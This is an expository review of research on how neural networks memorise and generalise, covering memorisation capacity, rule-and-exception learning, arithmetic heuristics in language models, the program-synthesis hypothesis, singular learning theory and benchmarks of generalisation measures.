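A language model that completes a sentence correctly may have stored the sentence or may simply know the language well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. The number of bits of a text x that the model has memorised is

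log₂(p_model(x) / p_reference(x)),

or zero if this is negative. If the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁶⁰, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. The answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" counts for little if the reference model can work it out too.

"How much do language models memorize?" measured the total capacity of GPT-style models by training them on random tokens, where there is nothing to generalise. The number of memorised bits rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

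At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, so it could have memorised at most about 0.05% of that text. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in their experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. Even so, most of what such a model gets right about its training text must come from patterns that many texts share.

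On real text, models memorised specifics of their training data until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns. Double descent began at about the point where the dataset's size exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues call this the start of grokking, but the change comes from enlarging the dataset rather than training for longer.

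Estimates of storage capacity depend on what they count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels.

In the same study, small transformers trained on modular division generalised immediately even when they had enough estimated capacity to memorise the whole training set, so a lack of capacity isn't the only reason models generalise. The explanation seems to be that small models memorise so slowly that they find the general procedure first. Memorising random labels that fill a fraction f of a model's capacity takes roughly 12e^(11.1f) passes through the data, or about 37 passes when f is a tenth and about 3,100 when it is a half.

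### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out when a single model can learn a rule and also store exceptions to it. Each input is a list of d random numbers. Most training labels follow a rule, the sign of w·x for a hidden vector w. The remaining fraction ε are chosen by coin toss and stand for facts. The learner isn't told which labels are facts, but it has to apply the rule to new inputs and also return the right label for every fact it has seen.

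The learner cannot distinguish the facts from label noise. The setting is therefore the same as in benign overfitting, except that fitting the noise is part of the task. A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts, since even one with exactly the right rule would get half the facts wrong.

A kernel method can do both, and a simple kernel shows why. Take

K = aρ + bρ²,

where ρ is the dot product of two inputs divided by d. An input compared with itself has ρ close to 1. Two different inputs with 1,000 coordinates typically have a ρ of about 0.03, which makes ρ² about 0.001. The term aρ links each input weakly to all the others, so the model can use it to learn the rule from many examples at once. The term bρ² is negligible unless the model meets the same input again, so the model can use it to store an exception without affecting its other answers.

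Suppose the model trains on squared error with a penalty of strength λ on its weights. If b is not too large, it learns the rule best when

b + λ = a(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

The right-hand side is 0.94a if 10% of the labels are facts and 5.28a if half of them are. The storage term b and the penalty λ are interchangeable here because both keep the facts from distorting the rule, but the penalty does so by making the model forget facts, while the storage term lets it remember them. If b alone equals the right-hand side, the model needs no penalty, recalls every fact, and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can with squared error. If b is smaller, the best penalty makes the model forget some facts, and if b is larger, the model keeps the facts but learns the rule less well. In one case where 10% of the labels were facts, the lowest error on the rule was 20.8%, compared with 20.1%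 for the best possible learner.

However, with squared error, a hundred times as much data reduces these kernels' error on the rule only tenfold, while the best possible learner would reduce it a hundredfold. It is an open question whether a network that learns its features could match the best possible rate and still store the facts.

Farné and colleagues also tried the task on photographs. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave each of 1,228 cars a random label. For each network, they froze all but the last set of weights, which they refitted with penalties of many different strengths. With random, untrained features, the version that best distinguished cats from dogs got many of the car labels wrong. With features from a trained four-layer network, the best version got every car label right. The photographs make the task easier than the theoretical problem, because a network can detect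 from the image that a car is an exception. The experiment also doesn't show that depth caused the difference.

These results show that a network can generalise without losing its memorised answers, provided they are stored in a way that does not affect its outputs on new inputs. Networks trained on modular addition had to lose their memorised answers because these did affect outputs on new inputs.

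### Stored facts that a model cannot use

The rules-and-facts task only requires a model to repeat its facts, but a language model also has to reason with them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can memorise facts without being able to reason with them. The researchers fine-tuned six models on facts that the models mostly did not know. A model might learn, for example, that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked the model which drug targets the genes that embryos express.

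| Model | Recall of biomedical facts | Chained questions | Chained questions after copying between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

The last column comes from an intervention. While the model answered a chained question, the researchers copied its representation of the entity in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer into another. They tried every pair of layers and kept the most effective pair. Copying adds no new information, yet every model became at least 2.5 times as accurate. It worked best from early or late layers into middle ones.

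Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores a new fact where the model can recall it directly, but not where its middle layers could combine it with another fact. Once the model can recall the fact, the loss is almost zero, which leaves little training signal to change anything else.

The copying results are an upper limit, because the researchers needed the right answers to choose the layers. Some of the gain could also come from disturbing the model in many ways and keeping the best outcome. Copying the representation of an unrelated fact raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 11.4% to 18.4%, so this effect is real but much smaller. Better evidence comes from a training method that uses no answers to chained questions. It adds a term to the loss that pulls an entity's representation halfway through the model towards its representation three-quarters of the way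 through. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two LLaMA models.

So even if a model has a general procedure for chaining facts, the procedure helps only with facts that reach the layers where it operates. The difficulty also depends on the question. When asked what two entities had in common, the models scored at least 77% without any help, probably because each stored fact already contained the answer.

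### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test of whether language models learn algorithms, because the rule is known and there are far too many problems to memorise. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". It used activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a different problem and records how the answer changes. The components that mattered formed a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance, the model studied most closely.

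Within this circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough for high accuracy on a given operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to simple patterns. For example, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's size or to whether it is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but a combination can. Neurons for results between 150 and 180, results between 155 and 165, and results ending in 8 would together leave only 158. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

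To test whether the neurons implement these heuristics, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off the neurons for several heuristics that applied to the same problem.

Only 3,200 neurons are important for addition, while there are about half a million ways to add two whole numbers with a total of up to 1,000, so the heuristics are not a lookup table. They partly resemble the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition, which also adds up several partial scores. However, a single formula guarantees that algorithm's result, whereas a collection of heuristics may not cover every case. When Llama3-8B made mistakes, it still had plenty of relevant heuristics, but they added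 slightly less to the right answer's score than they did on problems it got right.

The heuristics also do not seem to have replaced an earlier mechanism. If one existed, it had gone by step 23,000, the earliest saved version of Pythia that was good at arithmetic. From then until step 143,000, the heuristics developed gradually, and the model depended on them throughout. These findings count against the idea that a language model must acquire a single algorithm before it can generalise. However, people chose the list of patterns used to identify the heuristics, and 9% of the neurons matched none of them.

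In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more organised method of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of more readable features that closely reproduced the neurons' effects, and traced how these influenced one another. To add 36 and 59, the model used two pathways in parallel. One estimated the total as roughly 92, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total, so the model doesn't need an exact estimate or a carried digit.

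When prompted to explain how it got the answer, the model produced a description of the school method of carrying the 1. The features for adding a 6 and a 9 were also active in text that required the same sum without stating it, such as a citation where the year of a journal volume could be calculated from the volume number. This refines the account based on algorithms, because the parts are approximate or limited in scope, but the model reuses and combines them systematically.

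All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer without writing out any steps. Newer models often write out steps, so they could carry digits even if each step relies on heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues add that their models represent a number such as 226 as a single token, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

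Heuristics might be a by-product of training on text, where arithmetic is a small part of the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) therefore trained a transformer only on simulated planetary orbits from many solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions very accurately, including in systems it had not seen.

They then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They fine-tuned it on a few examples to predict the force on a planet. A model that already relied on Newton's law should learn this easily, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got one that made no physical sense, and different groups of solar systems gave different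 formulas.

The result limits what researchers can conclude from a model's good predictions. Kepler accurately described the elliptical motion of the planets decades before Newton explained it by gravity. A model could therefore generalise to new orbits from regularities in their shape and timing. These regularities are also a kind of rule, but a narrower kind that doesn't help the model predict forces.

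The test shows what the model draws on when it learns a related task, but the model could still contain information about forces that it can't use. In Dai and colleagues' work, models stored facts that they could not use until the representations were moved to a different layer.

### The same output from different representations

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) argued that how a network produces its output matters, even if the output is right for every possible input. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. Each picture came from a small network that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. Researchers can also display any hidden unit as a picture, by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation.

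In one Picbreeder network that draws a butterfly, the hidden units produce simple, mostly symmetrical pictures. When researchers used gradient descent to train a network to draw the same butterfly, the output was almost identical but the hidden units' pictures were irregular. They call this irregular structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it handles related things, such as the two wings, separately, and entangled because it mixes unrelated things. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising, learning new things and being creative.

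The butterfly is clear evidence that low error does not guarantee an orderly representation, but it can't show that disorder harms generalisation, because training covers every pixel and leaves no new inputs to test. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the original study, acknowledge that the evidence from language models is mixed. In favour of the hypothesis, they cite GPT-3, whose ability to count depended on what it was counting, and a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when they were reworded without changing their meaning. Against it, they cite several groups that have found orderly shapes in language models' activations for numbers, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rarer ones in fragments.

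The hypothesis is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of fracture. Sheppard and colleagues say that a model could perform well across many tasks by combining a large number of jumbled heuristics, so strong performance doesn't count against the hypothesis. They also accept that a representation people can't interpret may still be a good one.

Their main contribution is an experiment that changes the representation directly. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the main network's activations or attention patterns to a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The main network's loss includes the reconstruction error, which pushes the network towards regular patterns. The autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, so it does not adapt to the irregular ones. With this addition, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with more symmetrical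 hidden units, though not from every random start.

They then trained transformers on division modulo 97. The table shows the median number of steps until the network answered 99% of the held-out problems correctly. All runs in the table used weight decay.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Each attention connection separately | A layer's attention as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 98,000 | 98,000 |
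| On the best-reconstructed patterns only | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| On all patterns | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Not at all (random weights) | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |

Without weight decay, the fastest version needed 11,000 steps instead of about 1.26 million, although two of its eight runs never generalised. These figures leave out the computation needed to train the autoencoder, and the researchers chose its settings by trial and error. In the last row, a random autoencoder can speed up learning threefold, so some of the benefit comes from forcing activity into a few dimensions, regardless of what the autoencoder has learned.

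The experiment supports a link between regular representations and faster generalisation, on a task whose solution is very regular. It also weakens the claim that ordinary training leads to fractured representations, because the network trained with weight decay alone also developed regular patterns, though it took many more steps. Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models. They would have to adapt it for ordinary text, because it currently requires fixed-length inputs in which each position always has the same role.

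## The hypothesis that training finds simple programs

The trigonometric procedure for modular addition, the car detector in InceptionV1 and the arithmetic heuristics in Llama 3 all build a complicated computation out of simpler steps. Some interpretability researchers think deep networks in general do this. Their program-synthesis hypothesis is that training in effect searches for a simple program that accounts for the data, and that a trained network generalises because its program also works on new inputs. The hypothesis is still informal. Part of its appeal comes from an older theory of how an ideal learner would use simple programs.

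### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff worked out that theory in the 1960s. His ideal learner considers every possible computer program and gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−length), where length is measured in bits. As data arrive, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program assigned to those data. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. Suppose the data so far are 200 alternating 0s and 1s. The program "keep alternating" might take 30 bits, and "alternate 200 times, then output only 0s" might take 45. Both fit the data, but the first has 2¹⁵ times the weight of the second, so the learner predicts that the alternation will continue.

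This learner has a guarantee that doesn't assume the world is simple. Let q be any computable method of prediction, with a program of K bits. The average includes q with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the learner gives any sequence of observations at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that q gives it. A method's total loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the sequence, so the learner's total loss is at most K bits more than q's, however long the sequence. If a 1,000-bit program forecasts the weather well, the learner's total loss is at most 1,000 bits more than the program's over all the forecasts it ever makes.

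No computer can run Solomonoff's procedure, because some programs never finish and no general method can tell which ones. Even trying only the 100-bit programs, at a billion a second, would take about 40 trillion years. The hypothesis is that gradient descent reaches a similar result by assembling a program in small steps instead of listing candidates.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument starts from the networks that researchers have reverse-engineered most completely, which contain algorithms built from reusable parts. These networks may be unusual. Researchers chose modular addition, for example, because it is simple, and trained a small network on it with strong weight decay. They have produced nothing as complete for large language models. The methods can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that even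 causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing.

Proponents reply that small size and weight decay made these programs easier to read, but not different in kind from those in other networks. They compare interpretability researchers to neuroscientists studying a microprocessor. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that ran Atari games. These methods, such as recording each transistor's voltage or disabling one to see which games stop working, reveal little about how the chip processes information. A game's subroutines do not correspond to particular transistors, so one transistor may help to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound.

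The comparison shows that failing to find a program is weak evidence that there isn't one. However, the same defence could be made for a system with no program, so it can excuse any negative result. People can confirm that the microprocessor's programs are there by checking its original design, but nobody has anything like that for a language model.

Researchers disagree about how much help better tools will be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues have since reported that most neurons in large models are readable, which makes the legible cases look less exceptional. But their results also weaken the microprocessor defence. If neurons are the right level to study, proponents can't explain the missing programs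 by saying that researchers looked at the wrong level. They would have to say that the readable parts combine in ways too complicated to follow, which may well be true but makes it harder to call the program simple.

The argument's next claim is that algorithms appear together with generalisation. In modular addition, the network's answers depend on the algorithm, since removing the algorithm's frequencies ruins them. The link is weaker in other networks. Llama 3's heuristics work on most arithmetic problems but aren't a single algorithm, and the network that grokked photographs with a star in the corner had learned a shortcut. Counting the heuristics and the shortcut as programs would make the claim true of every network that generalises, but it would then no longer explain why some networks generalise and others don't.

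The hypothesis also requires the data to have a compact description. One reason to expect this is that, as far as anyone knows, a computer could simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. Approximation theory gives another reason. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs with an error of at most ε, standard methods need on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the function is. With 100 inputs, an r of 2 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10⁵⁰ parameters. Image networks have thousands of inputs but work with only millions of parameters, so the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary.

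Functions with short step-by-step computations are a natural candidate. A network of moderate size can reproduce any logic circuit of moderate size. Some functions also have a compact representation in a deep network but need exponentially many units in a shallow one, and most known examples consist of steps that build on one another. This is good evidence that the data have structure, and reasonable evidence that some of that structure is step-by-step. It doesn't show that the whole description is short, because a language model needs many facts that don't follow from any rule. A short program may also be impractical to run. Code that simulates the physics behind a photograph might be brief but would take vastly more steps than a network has layers.

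The claim that training prefers simple programs has the least direct support. The random-label experiment fits it well, since true labels have a short explanation and random ones don't. But a preference for any kind of simplicity would produce the same result, and Wilson's polynomial behaves the same way without containing anything one would call a program. In modular addition, the preference seems to come largely from weight decay, which penalises large weights rather than long programs.

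Proponents look for a more general source of this simplicity in the parameter-function map, which is the way a network's parameters determine its outputs. They argue that the optimiser doesn't explain it, because many optimisers work about equally well. They also rule out the usual loss, because it is a simple function of the network's outputs and much weaker methods use it too. Experiments on Boolean functions by Valle Pérez and colleagues support this view, but Peleg and Hein found that the optimiser mattered too.

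A preference for simple programs would also not explain how training finds a good program so quickly when it can only follow the local slope of the loss. One guess is that programs with parts in common lie close together in parameter space, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones. Nobody has yet stated this guess precisely enough to test it.

### What "program" adds to "function"

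Saying that training searches for programs might only be another way of saying that it fits curves, since every program computes a function. Proponents answer that fitting a polynomial or a decision tree searches a narrow class of functions that a person chose in advance. A deep network can express almost any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, yet training still finds one that generalises. This is a substantive claim, although it could be stated without the word "program".

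Two mechanisms can compute the same function but differ in whether they can be learned from partial data. A complete table of sums modulo 113 gives the same answers as the trigonometric algorithm. A learner that has seen only some of the pairs can work out the algorithm from them but can't fill in the rest of the table.

To apply the idea to other networks, researchers need a definition of "program". One proposal is that a program combines pieces that each take only a few inputs, as a logic gate takes two bits. This is meant to exclude lookup tables, which read the whole input at once. But a lookup table can be built out of logic gates, so the definition also needs to limit the number of pieces. It then excludes lookup tables mainly by requiring programs to be simple, meaning made of few pieces.

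A deeper problem is that weights can move smoothly from one solution to another, whereas programs change in discrete steps. During circuit formation, the modular-addition network contained both memorised answers and a growing part of the trigonometric procedure, so there is no natural point at which one program replaced the other.

### Programs extracted from small networks

For some small networks, software can do the whole translation from weights to code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. At each step, the network updates its hidden state (the numbers it carries from one item to the next) and uses it to compute an output.

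The system first searches for the smallest network that solves a task with 100% test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's outputs. Next, it groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. If this works, the network reduces to a table of which state follows which, and the system looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them in Python.

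When the network added two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carried digit. The resulting program was the ordinary method of adding column by column and carrying the 1. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that it adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers much longer than any in the tests.

The system found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. These included adding in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and keeping a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Some attempts nearly succeeded, but noise put a few wrong entries in the table. Other failures were more fundamental. For example, the networks found the most frequent number in a list using quantities that varied continuously, so their hidden states did not form a finite set.

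These results show that training can produce exact programs that software can recover without a person guessing the algorithm. They provide little evidence about how common this is, because every task had a known algorithm, the networks were as small as possible, and Michaud and colleagues dropped any task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

Legibility also depends heavily on the tools. In one example, the program extracted from a network that adds up the last five numbers simply stored five numbers and added them. Without the step that tidies the weights, the extracted program was still correct, but it started from constants such as 198 and 483 and mixed its variables in ways that nobody would recognise as a sum. A measure of simplicity based on this untidied code would have rated the same computation as far more complex.

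### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a better measure, one that does not depend on how the weights are arranged. The theory deals with models in which different parameters can produce the same function, such as a neural network with spare units. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, the network is effectively a smaller one. This hints at how smooth changes in weights could add or remove a discrete part.

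The theory measures how many parameters effectively count near a solution w*. Take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases.

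For a single parameter with loss w², the loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is the length of that interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

| Loss | Length at ε = 0.0001 | Length at ε = 0.00000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| 100w² | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |

A parameter that has no effect adds nothing to λ. If the loss is an ordinary quadratic bowl in d parameters, λ is d/2. Making the bowl steeper changes c but not λ, as the second row shows. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network leaves λ unchanged for the same reason. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also interprets λ as a description length. When the loss tolerance is already small, halving it adds about λ bits to the length needed to specify the parameters.

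The coefficient bears on learning through Watanabe's free-energy formula. A Bayesian learner starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings, and after n examples multiplies the probability of each setting w by e^(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. The free energy Fₙ of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the total weight in it, so the learner favours regions where Fₙ is low. In the form given by *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), and applied to the region around a solution w*, the formula is

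Fₙ = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

After n examples, the plausible settings are roughly those with a loss within 1/n of the minimum. They fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ log n, which is the second term.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 20. Ignoring the smaller terms, their free energies after 1,000 examples are 569 and 628, so the learner strongly favours the simpler solution. After 100,000 examples they are 50,115 and 49,230, so it favours the more accurate one. The preference changes at about 9,100 examples. If both solutions had the same loss, the learner would favour the one with the lower λ at any large n. *Patterning* (2026) therefore says that λ determines which algorithm is selected among those that fit the data equally well.

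λ is also directly linked to generalisation. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner's average loss on the next example equals the rise in its average free energy when that example is added. This is about L + λ/n, where L is the lowest loss the network can achieve on new data. A network with a million parameters and a λ of 500 would therefore generalise like an ordinary model with 1,000 parameters. This is one of the few exact statements of how a large network could behave like a small one. But it holds only in the limit of unlimited data for a network of fixed size, whereas the original puzzle concerns networks with many parameters for each training example. It also describes a Bayesian learner rather than a network trained by gradient descent.

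### Tracking the coefficient through training

Mathematicians have exact values of λ for only a few kinds of model, such as deep linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits on λ for three-layer networks with nonlinear units. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by repeatedly changing the trained parameters at random while pulling them towards low loss and back towards w*. They then multiply the average rise in loss by n/log n. If small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, the estimate is low. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

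In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum each went with a lower estimated coefficient and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks had a training loss near zero. The estimate therefore distinguished between networks that fit the training data about equally well. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a ResNet, so only comparisons between similar networks mean much. The experiment also doesn't show that the lower coefficient caused the better accuracy.

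*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracks the estimate through the training of a small language model with about 3 million parameters. It divides training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levels off, and looks for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
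| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no major change |

Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, they help the model predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". The components that later formed this circuit had started to connect in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's behaviour. Unlike the measures that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition, the coefficient can reveal a change without anyone knowing the mechanism in advance, although people still have to work out what changed.

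The order partly fits the free-energy account, because the language model learned crude statistics before more elaborate computations. But the estimate fell during the third stage of training, and the usual version of the account describes only rises. A fall at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the account to reinforcement learning, where it predicts a progression from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well.

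A second experiment makes it harder to equate a low coefficient with good generalisation. A transformer with about 50,000 parameters had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. Late in training, many of its weights went to zero and its estimated coefficient dropped sharply, so by this measure the model was becoming simpler. Over the same period, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

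Both models are case studies, and Hoogland and colleagues have not shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in structure. They also apply the estimator throughout training, although the coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss. Earlier work on small autoencoders gives some support to the comparison with Bayesian learning. In that work, Bayesian inference and gradient descent both switched abruptly between ways of encoding the data.

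### A low coefficient without a short program

For the program-synthesis hypothesis, λ would have to be low when the program is short. Lau and colleagues show with a one-parameter model that this need not be so:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Here f₁ is very simple, such as the function that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the table is the right answer, the solution is w = 0, and the squared error near it grows as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. If f₁ is right, the solution is w = 1, and the squared error near it grows as (1 − w)², so λ is 1/2. If f₁ and f₂ differ by about 1 on a typical input, keeping the squared error below 0.0001 allows any w up to 0.56 in the first case but requires w to be within about 0.001 of 1 in the second. The lookup table is therefore much easier to represent in this model than the simple function.

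Lau and colleagues wrote this partly in response to Joar Skalse, who had objected that explaining simplicity bias by a preference for a low λ is circular. They agree that the explanation is circular on its own, because λ measures what is simple for a particular model. They hope that the weights of a neural network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, in which case λ might follow program length. This conjecture is the step in the hypothesis that most needs a proof.

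### Learning skills one at a time

The loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, which is odd if networks learn discrete programs. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud and three colleagues, offers an explanation. It assumes that a model's abilities consist of separate skills, called quanta, which the model either has or lacks, and that the model learns the most frequently useful ones first.

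Suppose the kth skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1). After a model has learned the first n skills, the remaining avoidable loss comes from the later ones, whose combined share is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill takes the same number of parameters, avoidable loss falls as the same power of model size. With α = 1, for example, a model ten times as large learns ten times as many skills and has about a tenth of the avoidable loss. A model can learn each skill abruptly, but there are so many skills that the decline in total loss looks smooth.

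The paper tested this on an artificial task made of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether a particular set of bits contained an odd number of 1s. Networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows that the explanation is consistent, but the task was built from separate skills. For language models, the paper inferred the skills by grouping predictions that would change the parameters in similar ways. One group contained predictions that continued a numerical sequence. A smooth power law alone can't confirm the account, because theories without discrete skills also predict one.

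### What counts as one circuit

Accounts of training as a contest between circuits assume that circuits have definite boundaries. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) doubts that anyone has a clear enough idea of where these boundaries lie. CarolusRenniusVitellius tried treating circuits as units of selection, which survive or disappear under gradient descent as organisms do under natural selection, but found that the predictions vary greatly with how one defines a circuit and its environment, and that the obvious definitions don't seem consistent. The essay concludes that drawing these boundaries is the main problem, though its author had first thought it a detail to settle later.

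The essay tentatively proposes starting from what training does and looking for components that training selects together. That would at least make a circuit measurable. In modular addition, researchers could separate the general procedure from the memorised answers because the procedure used only five frequencies. In a language model, they would first have to decide which weights belong to which competing circuit.

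## Testing explanations by prediction, controls and proof

If researchers can choose a circuit's boundaries after seeing how training turned out, they can make an explanation based on competing circuits fit almost any result. Other explanations in interpretability carry the same risk, because a trained network is complicated enough to provide some support for many of them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe growing calls for claims that experiments could refute and other groups could reproduce. An explanation becomes more credible if it predicts results that nobody used to construct it, if the same method finds nothing in an untrained network, or if it is exact enough to support a proof.

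### Ranking networks by how well they generalise

Most theories of generalisation imply that some measurable quantity should be higher in networks that generalise worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 of these quantities in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven settings of an image network, such as depth and width, with three choices for each. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000. The researchers stopped training each network at about the same low training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have helped to predict the generalisation gap.

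Each measure's score is based on comparing every pair of networks. It is the share of pairs in which the network with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap, minus the share in which it had the smaller gap. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | All networks | Only depth changes | Only dropout changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.909 | 0 |
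| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| True gap with random error added | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

(Dropout switches off random units during training. The error in the last row has a standard deviation of two percentage points.)

Deeper networks had more parameters but smaller generalisation gaps, the reverse of what counting parameters would suggest. The spectral bound, which depends on how much each layer can stretch its input, ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The best measure was sharpness, which is based on how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error to 10%. Its score of 0.484 means it ranked about 74% of pairs correctly.

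A measure can also score well just by tracking one setting, such as network depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would score 0.362, almost as high as the path norm. They therefore also varied one setting at a time and averaged the seven resulting scores. On this average, the hypothetical depth measure scored 0.11, while the path norm scored 0.311 and sharpness 0.516, so both capture something besides depth.

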